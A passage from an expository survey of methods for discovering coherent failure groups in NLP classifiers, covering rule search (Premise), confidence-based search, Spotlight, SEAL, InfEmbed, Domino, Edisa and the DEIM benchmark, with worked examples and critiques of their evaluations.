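| RoBERTa | A "where" question names a chordate | 100% | 1.06% |

The first two rules point to skills ViLBERT lacked, reading text in a picture and reading a clock. iSEA's 5% threshold would have discarded every rule in the table.

Such small groups are hard to interpret. RoBERTa's three coverage figures correspond to 12, 4 and 3 errors out of 283, so the "kitchen" rule may rest on four questions. A random tenth of the data would usually contain none of them. A high error rate can also reflect bad labels or strict scoring. One question in the chordate group asks where a bird is likely to make its home. RoBERTa chose "nest", but the labelled answer was "forest". In the fruit group, ViLBERT located a lemon "on plate" and received no credit because the expected answer was "on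 right". Gao and colleagues recognize that the "where" rules for ViLBERT exposed a fault in the scoring method.

Gao and colleagues also used the rules to improve both models. For ViLBERT, they used 40 rules to identify questions that required reading and sent those questions to a second model designed to answer them. Accuracy on the main test set rose from 69.64% to 69.82%. The effect had to be small, since the rules redirected only 3.86% of the questions. For RoBERTa, they used keywords from 11 rules to select Wikipedia sentences as extra training text, and accuracy rose from 72.1% to 72.45%. They report no comparison with randomly selected Wikipedia text, so the second gain may have little to do with the rules.

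### Premise and the shortest description

Programs that score each rule separately tend to report the same group many times, as Slice Finder did with married people. Hedderich and colleagues' method, Premise, scores the whole set of rules together. It searches for the set that gives the shortest description of which words occur in which texts, when it is already known which texts the model got wrong.

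Suppose there are 20 questions, 10 answered wrong and 10 answered right, and a word occurs in 8 of them. There are 125,970 ways to choose 8 questions out of 20, so stating which ones contain the word takes log₂ 125,970 = 16.9 bits. If all 8 were answered wrong, there are only 45 possibilities once the wrong and right groups are described separately, which takes 5.5 bits. If 4 were answered wrong and 4 right, describing the groups separately takes 15.4 bits. Describing the rule also takes bits, more than the 1.5 saved in the second case, so Premise would keep the word in the first case and reject it in the second. After one rule is included, another rule for the same questions saves almost nothing, usually less than the bits needed to describe it.

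Premise starts with single words and repeatedly adds or merges rules, choosing the change that saves the most bits, until no change saves any more. A significance test removes candidates that could easily be due to chance. Rules can include alternatives, as in "what" together with one of "color", "colors" and "colour". Premise finds these using word vectors that place related words close together, so nobody has to list them.

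Hedderich and colleagues first planted 12 word combinations in about 3,400 newspaper sentences and labelled most of the affected sentences as errors. Each combination was in about 150 sentences, just under 5% of the total. Premise recovered the combinations with an F1 above 0.92, even with some noise in the labels. Without the significance test, its score fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. The planted words never occurred together in the original sentences, so the combinations were cleaner than most patterns in real text.

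Visual7W, a model that answers multiple-choice questions about pictures, was correct 54% of the time. Premise found 29 patterns in its errors, including "how many" and "on top of". A decision tree trained on the same errors produced 4,309 patterns, too many to read. Premise also finds patterns in what a model gets right. Visual7W almost always answered questions about who took a photo correctly, because the expected answer was nearly always "photographer".

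The best test of Premise's usefulness was on named entity recognition, which means finding names in a text and classifying them as people, places or organizations. A model trained on one dataset scored an F1 of 0.93 on that dataset but only 0.61 on another, OntoNotes. Premise found 190 patterns in OntoNotes. Some showed that OntoNotes uses special codes for brackets. Others, with words such as "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel", led to Bible passages that nobody had labelled.

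Hedderich and colleagues took the 50 patterns that saved the most bits and sampled up to five training sentences for each. Fine-tuning the model on these 240 sentences raised its F1 to 0.67, while fine-tuning on random sentences raised it to 0.62. They repeated the experiment 20 times, and the difference was much larger than the variation between runs. The comparison with random sentences shows that the patterns identified useful training data, and it makes this stronger evidence than Gao and colleagues have for their gains. However, part of the gain may come from learning OntoNotes's conventions, such as ignoring names in the Bible, which would raise the score without making the model better at finding names.

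The three methods had different aims, and their results aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Which rules it keeps | Tasks | Measured improvement of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| iSEA | All rules above the average error rate with at least 5% support | NLI and tweet sentiment | None attempted |
| Gao and colleagues | Rules that are right at least 60% of the time when they predict an error | Picture questions and CommonsenseQA | 0.18 and 0.35 percentage points of accuracy |
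| Premise | The set that gives the shortest description | Picture questions and named entities | F1 from 0.61 to 0.67, against 0.62 with random sentences |

Neither Gao and colleagues nor the Premise team tested sentiment classification or NLI. Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues later announced a Python library that makes Premise easier to apply to other classifiers (*Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns*, 2023).

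In *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Premise and other methods on the outputs of large language models. They looked for planted differences between two sets of texts, so the label recorded which set a text came from rather than whether a model was wrong. On emails with planted phrases of up to ten words, Premise scored an F1 of 0.37, and the other methods that could process the emails scored 0. Premise often found only part of a phrase, such as "hope", "email", "finds" and "well" without "I" and "you". With credit for partial matches, its precision was 0.9 and its recall 0.7. In another test, with planted differences in the adjectives of film reviews, it missed many of the rarer words. The patterns Premise reports are therefore usually real, but a model may have other weaknesses that Premise misses.

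### When a shared word describes a failure group

Any rule of the form "contains this word" selects a coherent group by definition, and the group is a failure group if its error rate is clearly raised. This standard is low, since even a rule about "from" can meet it. Yuan and colleagues suggest that prepositions such as "from" and "after" may sometimes point to problems with place or time, but that others may be noise.

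A word shared by many errors helps a developer only if it is related to the mistakes. "How many" is related because it calls for counting. "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel" don't cause errors themselves, but they help a reader find the unlabelled Bible passages, which all have the same problem. The errors containing "island" involved at least three unrelated problems, so collecting more sentences about islands might improve the model's knowledge of Greek geography without reducing its trouble with banks. The error rate can't distinguish these cases, so somebody has to read the examples or, better, change the word and run the model again.

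Some failure groups have no word in common. Yuan and colleagues point out that "not her best work" and "her best work, not to be missed" use much the same words, although the first is criticism and the second is praise. WordNet and word vectors can extend a rule from "bird" to other animals or from "color" to "colour", but neither has a category for contempt. A rule search therefore could not group "Better at putting you to sleep than a sound machine" with reviews that express contempt in different words, unless the model's own representations already placed them close together and the program grouped texts by those representations.

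## Clustering a model's internal representations

Clustering assumes that inputs a model misclassifies for the same reason lie close together in its internal representation. When they do, a program can find such a group by looking for a region with many errors.

Errors are likely to cluster to some extent. A classifier computes its answer directly from the last hidden layer, so two reviews with nearly the same vector get nearly the same probabilities. If they also have the same label, their losses are nearly equal. But errors that are close together may have different causes. A sarcastic review and a badly spelled one could end up side by side because the network treated both as praise. A network that can't detect sarcasm at all may also scatter sarcastic reviews among sincere ones with similar vocabulary, so errors with the same cause may not form a cluster.

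### The search for confident mistakes

An early version of the idea used the words of the input and the model's confidence instead of a hidden layer. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a method for finding "unknown unknowns", errors that a classifier makes with high confidence. It is meant for someone who uses a classifier built by others and has only unlabelled texts to check it on. The program chooses which texts a person should label, up to a fixed budget. The method assumes that such errors occur in particular regions of the data, not at random, and that the available features can distinguish those regions.

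The program first divides the texts into groups, each with a short description, such as "contains *dull* but not *funny*" (an invented example). A description gets a lower penalty if its texts resemble one another in vocabulary and confidence and differ from the texts of other groups. The program repeatedly picks the description that covers the most remaining texts relative to its penalty, until it has covered them all.

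It then treats the groups like slot machines with unknown payouts, a set-up known as a multi-armed bandit. At each step, it picks the group with the highest sum of average reward so far and an uncertainty bonus, which is larger for groups it has rarely tried. It draws a random text from that group and obtains its label. A confident error earns a reward of 1, minus up to 0.2 for the effort of reading a long text. Since every draw removes a text from the group, older results count for less. If a group had 50 texts left after an earlier draw and has 40 now, that draw counts 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8 times as much as a new one.

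In one sentiment test, Lakkaraju and colleagues split 10,000 sentences from film reviews into training and test halves and removed some subgroups of negative sentences from the training half. They then searched for negative sentences that the classifier labelled positive with a confidence above 0.65. In a second sentiment test, they trained a classifier on Amazon reviews of electronics and tested it on reviews of books.

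The errors were concentrated in some groups. Lakkaraju and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is lower when fewer groups hold most of the errors. On all their datasets, entropy was 32% to 37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes. For example, splitting eight errors across four groups as 5, 2, 1 and 0 gives 35% lower entropy than splitting them evenly. The full method also did better than simpler strategies, such as labelling the least confident predictions first. But Lakkaraju and colleagues describe the contents of their groups only for pictures of cats and dogs, so the text results don't show whether the groups were coherent.

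The film-review test may also have been too easy. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, recreated it by training a decision tree on the words and deleting the training sentences in one branch. The deleted sentences therefore shared certain words, and the classifier's errors probably did too. If the original team did much the same, it partly built its first assumption into the data. The Amazon test is more realistic in this respect.

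Bansal and Weld objected mainly to how the bandit is rewarded. It gets the same reward for an error nearly identical to the first as for an error of a new kind, so it keeps searching the same region of the data. On the pictures, the first five errors it found were mostly similar-looking tabby cats near a cage. Bansal and Weld proposed rewarding errors that cover different regions. When scored this way, their search did 43% better than the bandit on the film-review sentences and 42% better on the Amazon reviews, although the bandit was not designed for that measure.

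Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, question whether the errors were surprising. A classifier that is 65% confident should be wrong 35% of the time, so finding such errors may only show that its confidence is accurate. They divided the number of errors found by the number expected from the classifier's confidence scores. If a search checks 100 texts with a confidence of 70% each, it should find 30 errors, and finding 45 would give a ratio of 1.5. On the film-review sentences, the bandit had a similar ratio to three other search methods, including simply checking the least confident predictions first. The elaborate grouping therefore brought little benefit on this dataset by their measure.

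### How Spotlight finds a region

Spotlight searches the network's own representation and needs a label for every example. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, give each example a weight that depends on its distance from a centre μ:

*k*<sub>i</sub> = max(1 − τ‖*x*<sub>i</sub> − μ‖², 0)

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the example's vector in the last hidden layer, and τ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. An example at the centre has weight 1, and one at a distance of 1/√τ or more has weight 0. The program looks for the μ and τ that maximize the weighted average loss,

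Σ *k*<sub>i</sub>ℓ<sub>i</sub> ÷ Σ *k*<sub>i</sub>, subject to Σ *k*<sub>i</sub> ≥ *S*,

where ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the loss of example *i* and *S* is the minimum total weight. Without *S*, the spotlight would shrink to the single example with the highest loss.

In an invented example, six reviews have one-dimensional representations, and *S* is 2. The table compares two spotlights with τ = 0.5, one centred on each region.

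| Position | Loss | Weight with μ = 1 | Weight with μ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 2.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weighted average loss | | 1.55 | 2.20 |

The review at position 1 has the highest loss, perhaps because its label is wrong, but its neighbours are easy. The spotlight therefore settles on position 7, where all three reviews are hard.

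To find a second region, the program multiplies each loss by 1 − *k*<sub>i</sub>/max *k* and searches again. In the example, the losses at positions 6, 7 and 8 become 1.0, 0 and 1.0, so the next spotlight moves to position 1. Reviews at the edge of a spotlight keep part of their loss and can reappear in a later one.

The program starts with a spotlight that covers the whole dataset and gradually narrows it, using a penalty to keep the total weight from falling below *S*. Each spotlight took less than a minute on one GPU.

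The user has to choose *S*. d'Eon and colleagues tried values from 0.1% to 10% of the dataset. The smallest spotlights were too selective for them to see what the examples had in common, and the largest included too much. They settled on 5% for text, a total weight of 1,000 in a sample of 20,000 reviews. A rare failure group can't fill a spotlight of that size. If a spotlight gives equal weight to 100 reviews with a loss of 3.0 and 900 with a loss of 0.3, its average loss is only 0.57.

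### Spanish reviews, novels and returned products

d'Eon and colleagues ran Spotlight on 20,000 Amazon reviews with a DistilBERT sentiment model. The model had learned from SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, so the test also measured how well it coped with new kinds of text. Reading the reviews with the most weight revealed few patterns. They therefore listed the words that were unusually frequent in each spotlight.

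| Spotlight | Their description | Some of the frequent words | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reviews in Spanish | "que", "como", "las", "por" | 79.1 |
| Second | Long reviews of novels | "super", "wearing", "job", "bigger", "killing", "slip" | 88.7 |
| Third | Customer service | "problem", "returned", "unfortunately", "que", "las" | 80.7 |

The Spanish reviews are the best text result. They have an obvious common feature, and the model consistently classified them as negative, plausibly because it had learned only from English sentences. Nobody had to think of checking for other languages to find them. A rule search might also have reported "que" if enough reviews contained it, but d'Eon and colleagues don't say how many were in Spanish.

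The description of the second spotlight is less convincing. "Wearing", "bigger" and "slip" would suit reviews of clothes at least as well as reviews of novels, and the reviews are on average only 12% longer than those in the Spanish spotlight. In the third, "returned" and "problem" fit the description, but "que" and "las" suggest that some Spanish reviews were left over from the first. d'Eon and colleagues don't report each spotlight's error rate or what fraction of it fits the description. Like rule search, naming a spotlight by its frequent words is also difficult when the group shares no vocabulary.

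Sorting the reviews by loss would have been less useful because those with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled. One of dozens of such reviews called a CD a waste of money and added "One star is too high", although its rating was 4 or 5 stars. Spotlight largely avoided these reviews because a mislabelled review can lie among correctly labelled reviews with low losses, like the review at position 1 in the example.

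d'Eon and colleagues also compared Spotlight with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds and ignores the losses. They fitted 20 clouds to the Amazon reviews, so that a typical cloud would be about as large as a spotlight. Two of them had a higher average loss than the first spotlight but contained fewer reviews. d'Eon and colleagues describe these as less widespread errors, which is fair, but a developer might still want to know about them. On faces, everyday objects and film ratings, the first spotlight had a higher loss than any cloud. That is hardly surprising, because only Spotlight uses the losses to choose its region. The comparison says nothing about whether the members of a spotlight have more in common than the members of a cloud.

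### Less clear results on SQuAD

For question answering, d'Eon and colleagues analysed a DistilBERT model on 10,386 SQuAD questions and found the results more ambiguous. The model produces a separate vector for each token, so they used the vector of a special marker at the start of the input to represent the whole question and passage. That vector may not encode what makes a question hard.

The spotlights drew attention to questions about packet switching and civil disobedience, the two topics with the highest average loss. Spotlight had no information about topics, so it found a real difference. The individual questions with the highest losses revealed only civil disobedience as a difficult topic. But the topic of a Wikipedia article doesn't explain why the model answered a question wrongly, and d'Eon and colleagues found little structure beyond these topics. The second spotlight was especially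 hard to interpret. Its frequent words came from American football, such as "touchdowns" and "yards", while its frequent topics were civil disobedience, the Yuan dynasty and comb jellies, a group of sea animals.

The word "why" in the first spotlight's list may be a better clue to the model's errors than the topics are. Two experts using Errudite had noticed that BiDAF, a different model, did badly on "why" questions. The list alone doesn't show whether this model had the same weakness, but an analyst could compare its accuracy on "why" questions within and outside the two topics.

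### How SEAL clusters errors and names them

SEAL has a language model describe each group. Rajani, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *SEAL*, used GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, which puts the tool at the very end of the period before such models. SEAL works in five steps:

1. It computes each example's loss and its vector in the last hidden layer.
2. It keeps only the examples with the highest losses, typically the top 1% or 2%.
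3. It clusters their vectors with k-means++. The algorithm starts with *k* centres spread across the data, assigns each example to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its examples, then repeats the last two steps.
4. It splits any cluster that is too large until each has fewer than 25 examples.
5. It sends the texts of each cluster to GPT-3 and asks for a short label.

For *n* examples, SEAL sets *k* to about √(*n*/2). In a dataset of 20,000 reviews, the top 2% is 400 reviews, which form 14 clusters averaging 28 or 29 reviews. Many of these exceed the limit of 25 and need splitting. Rajani and colleagues introduced the limit because GPT-3 gave larger clusters generic labels such as "movies reviews".

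The second step removes the correctly classified examples before clustering, so a cluster, like a sample of errors read by hand, includes no correct predictions for comparison. The prompt instructs GPT-3 to list the topics or concepts most relevant to the texts. It doesn't mention errors or the model's predictions, so it doesn't direct GPT-3 to look for a cause of the errors.

### SEAL's groups and their error rates

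Rajani and colleagues tested whether a group really was harder by measuring the model's accuracy on every review in the evaluation set that matched GPT-3's label for the group, including reviews the model had classified correctly. They don't explain how they decided which reviews matched. They tested DistilBERT on Amazon reviews and IMDB film reviews, and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on Yelp reviews. The last column of this selection is calculated from the rounded accuracies.

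| Dataset (overall accuracy) | Group label | Reviews | Accuracy | Errors, with the number expected at the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (95%) | Club reviews | 574 | 90% | 57, expected 29 |
| Yelp (95%) | Movie theater reviews | 231 | 85% | 35, expected 12 |
| Yelp (95%) | Waterfront business reviews | 11 | 72% | 3, expected 0.6 |
| Amazon (89%) | Vacuum cleaner reviews | 34 | 76% | 8, expected 4 |
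| Amazon (89%) | *Eragon* book reviews | 28 | 67% | 9, expected 3 |
| Amazon (89%) | SD card reviews | 13 | 61% | 5, expected 1.4 |
| IMDB (86%) | Movies starring "Bill" | 644 | 79% | 135, expected 90 |
| IMDB (86%) | Foreign films | 262 | 80% | 52, expected 37 |

The SD card group has the lowest accuracy, but it contains only 13 reviews, and the model got 8 of them right. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 32% to 86%, so even the upper end is just below the overall accuracy of 89%. If SD card reviews were no harder than others, five or more errors in 13 reviews would occur about 1% of the time.

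Even that 1% is too favourable, because SEAL formed the groups from errors in the same dataset that Rajani and colleagues used to measure accuracy. As with the 172 subpopulations tested at Salesforce, a few small groups will have many errors by chance, and a search that starts from errors tends to find those groups. SEAL started with the highest losses, so all five SD card errors could be the ones from which GPT-3 generated the label.

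The same problem affects the larger groups. A cluster that GPT-3 labelled had up to 24 reviews, and all of them were probably errors, since the top 2% of losses are errors whenever the model gets more than 2% of its answers wrong. Without 24 of its errors, the club group's error rate falls from 10% to about 6%, close to the Yelp average of 5%. The movie theatre group also falls to about 5%, and foreign films fall from 20% to about 12%, below the IMDB average. Only the "Bill" group, at about 18%, remains clearly above its dataset's average of 14%. This correction removes too many errors, because any group of that size would include some of the highest losses. But it shows how much of the apparent weakness might come from how the reviews were selected. Measuring accuracy on reviews that SEAL had never processed would have shown whether the model is really weaker on these groups.

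Rajani and colleagues also left out groups with generic labels, such as "customer reviews" and "book reviews", and published only those whose labels had a proper name or a more specific description. They don't say how many groups they left out, so the results don't show how often the examples in a cluster shared a specific feature.

Some of the remaining cluster names fit poorly. An appendix lists examples from clusters with suspected labelling mistakes, including one called "Terrible dry cleaners in Phoenix". The three reviews printed for it are about a dry cleaner, the price of drinks at a bar and a bead shop. All three are marked as positive in the dataset, although the first two contain complaints. The cluster may therefore have gathered mislabelled reviews, which would be useful to find, but a developer going by its name would look for a problem with dry cleaners. Other names were more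 helpful. Names like "trashy movies" for supposedly positive reviews led Rajani and colleagues to examples where the model was right and the dataset wrong.

They also prove that SEAL's labels are stable under certain conditions, and conclude that two users with different splits of a dataset would get similar labels. The theorem covers only evaluation sets that differ in far fewer than √*n* examples, or about 141 for 20,000 reviews. Two random splits usually differ in many more. The proof also assumes that the clustering is the best possible, which k-means++ doesn't guarantee, and it doesn't show that the labels are good descriptions.

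### Whether a topic explains an error

The label "SD card reviews" describes a coherent group, but it doesn't explain why a sentiment model would misclassify them. Customers may praise a new card by describing how the old one failed, though that explanation would apply equally to reviews of batteries and suitcases. Technical vocabulary may also cause the errors. Counterfactual rewriting could test this second explanation, for instance by replacing "SD card" with "phone case" and running the model again, but Rajani and colleagues report no such test.

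The Yelp examples suggest that errors on different topics share a cause. In the club group, one customer praises the nightlife of Southern California before complaining that Phoenix has none, and another recalls how good the same bar used to be. In the chain restaurant group, a customer expected "nothing great" and was pleasantly surprised. All three reviews compare the business with another place, an earlier time or an expectation, and the model seems to have based its prediction on the wrong side of the comparison, so collecting more club reviews might not fix the errors.

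Rajani and colleagues describe a similar discovery in their case study. The user reads the reviews with the highest losses, notices that customers' experiences differed from their expectations, and then uses the clusters to find more reviews like these. This pattern explains the errors better than any label in the table, but the user found it by reading errors, and the clustering helped only after the user had a hypothesis.

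### Similar influence from the training data

Other clustering tools from 2022 included Domino and Edisa (*Discover, Explanation, Improvement*). In *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), Wang, Adebayo and colleagues observe that clustering representations from the last hidden layer works well in practice, but that it is less clear why nearby representations should share a cause of error. Their method, InfEmbed, defines two errors as having the same cause if the same training examples influenced them in the same way. A training example's influence on an error is the estimated change in the loss on that error if the training example were removed.

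When InfEmbed considers only the last layer, the similarity between two examples is

(*y* − *p*)·(*y*′ − *p*′) × (*x*·*x*′).

The first factor is the dot product of the two examples' errors, *y* − *p*, where *y* is the correct label written as ones and zeros and *p* is the model's probabilities. The second factor is the similarity of their representations, as in earlier methods. If the model gives a positive review a 10% probability of being positive, *y* − *p* is (0.9, −0.9). For two such reviews, the first factor is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. If the second review is instead a negative one with the opposite mistake, the factor is −1.62. If it is a positive review that the model correctly rates 90% positive, the factor is 0.18. The formula therefore gives some support to clustering by representation, but only among examples with similar labels and predictions.

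Wang and colleagues tested InfEmbed on AG News, where a BERT model sorts news articles into four categories. The model made 475 errors on 7,600 articles. Nine of the 25 clusters had at least ten articles and an accuracy of 10% or less. Together they contained 452 articles, with an accuracy of 3%, and accounted for about 92% of the model's errors.

The low accuracy comes largely from the method, so this is a less complete account of the model's weaknesses than it sounds. InfEmbed forms its clusters using both the correct labels and the predictions, so it tends to separate errors from correct answers. With four categories, there are only 12 ways to confuse one with another, and a simple table of these confusions might divide the errors in much the same way.

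One cluster contained 45 business articles that the model had misclassified as "world", including reports on a British supermarket chain and on cocoa farmers in the Ivory Coast. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may predict "world" for any text with a country name. The cluster isn't enough to confirm this, because it contains none of the business articles with country names that the model classified correctly. Another cluster held 139 articles, most of them labelled "science/technology" but classified as "business". They included reports on Intel's profits and Google's new search software, for which either category would be reasonable. InfEmbed can also list the training examples that most increased a cluster's loss, but the user still has to work out which features of those examples caused the errors.

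## Measuring whether discovered groups are coherent

Demonstrations of clustering tools usually ended with a list of groups, each with a name and a few examples. Such a list leaves four questions open, which the demonstrations tended to treat as one:

1. Do the members of the group share a feature?
2. Does the group contain most of the examples that have this feature?
3. Does the model also fail on new examples with the feature?
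4. Does a person who reads the group arrive at the right description of it?

Misclassified examples can share a feature even when the model is usually right on examples with that feature. Suppose a program returns 20 misclassified reviews of SD cards. If the dataset contains 300 more SD card reviews that the model got right, the 20 are a small and misleading part of the SD card reviews, and the model will probably do well on new ones too. Someone who reads the 20 reviews might also describe them as "reviews of electronics" and then collect the wrong data.

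### Homogeneity and completeness

A group's homogeneity (*h*) is the fraction of its members that have a given feature. Its completeness (*c*) is the fraction of all examples with that feature that are in the group. A tiny group can easily be homogeneous, and a group containing the whole dataset is always complete, so researchers often combine the two measures in a harmonic mean, V = 2*hc* ÷ (*h* + *c*), which is high only if both are high.

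Hua, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Discover, Explain, Improve*, introduced DEIM, a benchmark for slice discovery on text. Their versions of the measures count only misclassified texts:

- homogeneity = misclassified members with the feature ÷ all members of the group
- completeness = misclassified members with the feature ÷ all misclassified texts with the feature

(The paper divides homogeneity by *k*, its symbol for the number of slices, but only dividing by the size of the group makes sense.) The difference matters for the invented sentiment classifier from the beginning, which misclassified 16 of the 40 product comparisons in a dataset of 1,000 reviews.

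| Group | Members that are comparisons | Comparisons that are in the group | Homogeneity in DEIM | Completeness in DEIM | V in DEIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 misclassified comparisons | 100% | 20% | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| All 40 comparisons | 100% | 100% | 40% | 100% | 57% |
| The 16 misclassified comparisons and 24 unrelated errors | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% | 57% |
| All 1,000 reviews | 4% | 100% | 1.6% | 100% | 3% |

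The second row is the failure group a developer would want because it contains every comparison and nothing else. DEIM's measure gives it the same score as a group in which most members have nothing to do with comparisons, and a lower score than a group of eight errors picked from it. Counting only errors is reasonable for explaining errors, but it makes the score depend on the group's error rate as well as its coherence.

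### Domino and planted weaknesses

Computing any of these scores requires knowing which groups the program should have found. For *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) therefore built 1,235 test settings, each with a dataset, a model and at least one labelled slice on which the model did badly. They created these weaknesses by making a subclass rare in the training data, corrupting some of its labels, or tying the correct answer to something irrelevant. For example, if most training pictures of birds also show sky, a classifier may report birds in empty skies.

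The Domino program first encodes each picture with a network such as CLIP, which places pictures and matching captions close together. It then clusters the pictures by fitting a Gaussian mixture model to their encodings, labels and predictions, so pictures in the same cluster tend to have similar content and the same kind of error. Finally, it describes each cluster by subtracting the average encoding of the cluster's most common class from the cluster's centre and returning the phrase that CLIP places closest to the result, out of thousands supplied beforehand.

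Domino identified the planted slice in 36% of the settings, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. Its first-choice phrase named the slice, or used a synonym, for 35% to 41% of the slices in natural images, depending on the kind of weakness. Eyuboglu and colleagues scored each discovered group by counting how many of its ten strongest members belonged to the planted slice. This score measures only homogeneity, because a group can get the maximum score even if it leaves out a thousand other pictures from the slice. The score also doesn't count real weaknesses that nobody planted, so the researchers ran further tests with simulated models whose other errors were random.

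Two of the findings cast doubt on the usual design of the text tools. Spotlight and SEAL cluster the last hidden layer of the classifier under study. With natural images and trained models, using that layer scored almost 15 percentage points lower than using general-purpose image representations. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on an irrelevant feature, because its own representation then has to encode that feature. In those cases, a simple baseline that sorted the pictures by label and prediction did better than Domino's mixture model. All the tests used photographs, chest X-rays or recordings of brain activity, so they don't show how well any of these methods works on text.

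### How Edisa forms groups of texts

Edisa, which Hua and colleagues presented together with DEIM, adapts the mixture model to text classifiers. It describes each text by three vectors: its representation *z* (compressed to fewer dimensions), the model's predicted probabilities *p*, and the difference between the correct label and those probabilities, *e* = *y* − *p*. This difference, which InfEmbed later used too, is close to (0, 0) when the model is confident and correct.

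Each slice *j* has one bell-shaped cloud for each of the three vectors. Edisa scores how well a text fits the slice by

*L*<sub>j</sub> = *P*(*j*) × *P*(*z*|*j*)<sup>γ</sup> × *P*(*e*|*j*)<sup>λ</sup> × *P*(*p*|*j*)<sup>μ</sup>.

*P*(*j*) is the slice's share of all texts, and the exponents set how much each vector counts. The program alternates between assigning texts to slices and re-estimating the clouds. Then it marks every slice with accuracy below a threshold as an error slice. Domino treats labels and predictions as categories, but Hua and colleagues found that Edisa's continuous version worked with a wider range of exponents.

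New texts have no labels, so Edisa can't compute *e* for them. Instead, it computes the fit for each possible label and adds the results. In this invented example, a model gives a new review a 70% probability of being positive, and all three exponents are 1.

| | Slice of errors | Slice of correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all texts | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Fit of the representation | 0.6 | 0.1 |
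| Fit of the prediction | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Fit of *e* if the review is positive | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Fit of *e* if the review is negative | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Product, with the two fits of *e* added | 0.054 | 0.032 |

Edisa puts the review in the slice of errors and so predicts that the model is wrong. If Edisa were given the review's positive label, the products would be 0.006 and 0.029, and it would choose the other slice. Without the label, the sums for *e* are nearly equal (0.9 and 1.0), so the choice depends on the representation and the model's prediction.

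Giving *e* a lot of weight therefore helps on labelled texts but hurts on new ones. On CoLA, the grammar dataset, about 60% of the texts that Edisa flagged as likely errors were errors when λ was 0.2, but only 40% when it was 0.5. Hua and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for finding errors in new texts and to 1 for explaining errors in labelled texts. Edisa's results on the two tasks therefore come from different sets of groups, and the benchmark reports shared features only for the set used to explain errors.

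### Finding errors in the DEIM benchmark

DEIM covers nine datasets. Six are CoLA, MultiNLI, SST-2, a version of SST with five grades of sentiment, QNLI (whether a sentence contains the answer to a question) and QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing). The other three are sets of online comments from Jigsaw that mention gender, race or religion, which the model has to classify as toxic or harmless. Hua and colleagues trained large versions of BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each dataset, for a total of 27 models.

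The benchmark's first module, Discover, tests whether a program can predict which unlabelled texts a model will misclassify. The score is the percentage of flagged texts that the model misclassifies. The following averages cover all nine datasets.

| Model | Edisa | Domino | Least confident predictions | Random texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.3% | 50.7% | 51.3% | 31.2% |
| RoBERTa | 57.0% | 46.7% | 50.2% | 31.6% |
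| ELECTRA | 54.1% | 37.7% | 48.6% | 18.1% |

(The ELECTRA figures for Edisa and for the least confident predictions are recalculated from the nine individual results, because the paper's printed averages, 51.2% and 47.3%, don't match them.)

Edisa did better than Domino for 25 of the 27 models. Compared with the simple method of flagging the least confident predictions, it did better for 19 models, the same for 3 and worse for 5. The comparison with Domino isn't quite fair, because the two programs flagged different numbers of texts. For ELECTRA on QQP, Domino flagged 3,159 and Edisa only 152, and a longer list will usually include more texts that the model got right. Domino presumably also ran without the network that links pictures and captions, which was one of its main strengths on images.

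Edisa found few errors, which the percentages don't show. On CoLA, it flagged 38 of 1,043 sentences for BERT, and BERT had misclassified 24 of them. Picking the 38 least confident predictions would have found 21 errors. BERT made about 228 errors in total, so Edisa found roughly a tenth of them.

BERT and RoBERTa were also surprisingly weak, misclassifying 35% and 37% of the MultiNLI pairs, whereas ELECTRA misclassified 13%. A large RoBERTa model normally misclassifies about 10% on this task, so something probably went wrong in training. Weaker models give Edisa more errors to learn from, and Hua and colleagues suspect that it did worse with ELECTRA because ELECTRA made too few errors.

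A tool can find errors without forming coherent groups. Hua and colleagues tested a version of Edisa that used only the predicted probabilities, so its groups were just ranges of confidence. On QNLI, 57.8% of the texts it flagged were errors, compared with 60.1% for the full version, which also used a representation of the text. On CoLA, the representation seemed to help much more, raising the figure from 44.9% to 63.2%, but the full version flagged only half as many sentences. That result was also sensitive to the settings, since increasing the representation's exponent from 0.15 to 0.2 lowered the figure to 50%.

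### Coherence scores in DEIM

The second module, Explain, tests whether the error slices correspond to features a person can understand. Hua and colleagues compiled a list of 38 features that programs can detect:

- 3 surface features, which are length, word frequency and foreign words
- 16 syntactic features, such as negation, passive voice, comparatives and "why" questions
- 19 "pragmatic" features, such as mentions of religion or nationality, toxicity, emotional tone and the number of organizations named

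One Edisa example from CoLA shows what a coherent slice could look like. A model accepted the ungrammatical sentences "That's the most kind answer that I ever heard", "That's a most kind answer that I ever heard" and "That's a kindest answer that I ever heard". All three misuse a superlative, but they are nearly identical, so almost any representation would place them close together. A slice like this is therefore weak evidence that Edisa can group superlatives in sentences that have no other words in common.

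Hua and colleagues first tested the programs on planted features. For each feature, they mixed the misclassified texts that had it with an equal number of random texts and checked how well the error slices recovered the misclassified ones. Edisa, which had a clear lead in finding errors, did only slightly better than Domino on this test. It had an average precision of 19.4% and a recall of 59.1%, against 19.1% and 53.5% for Domino.

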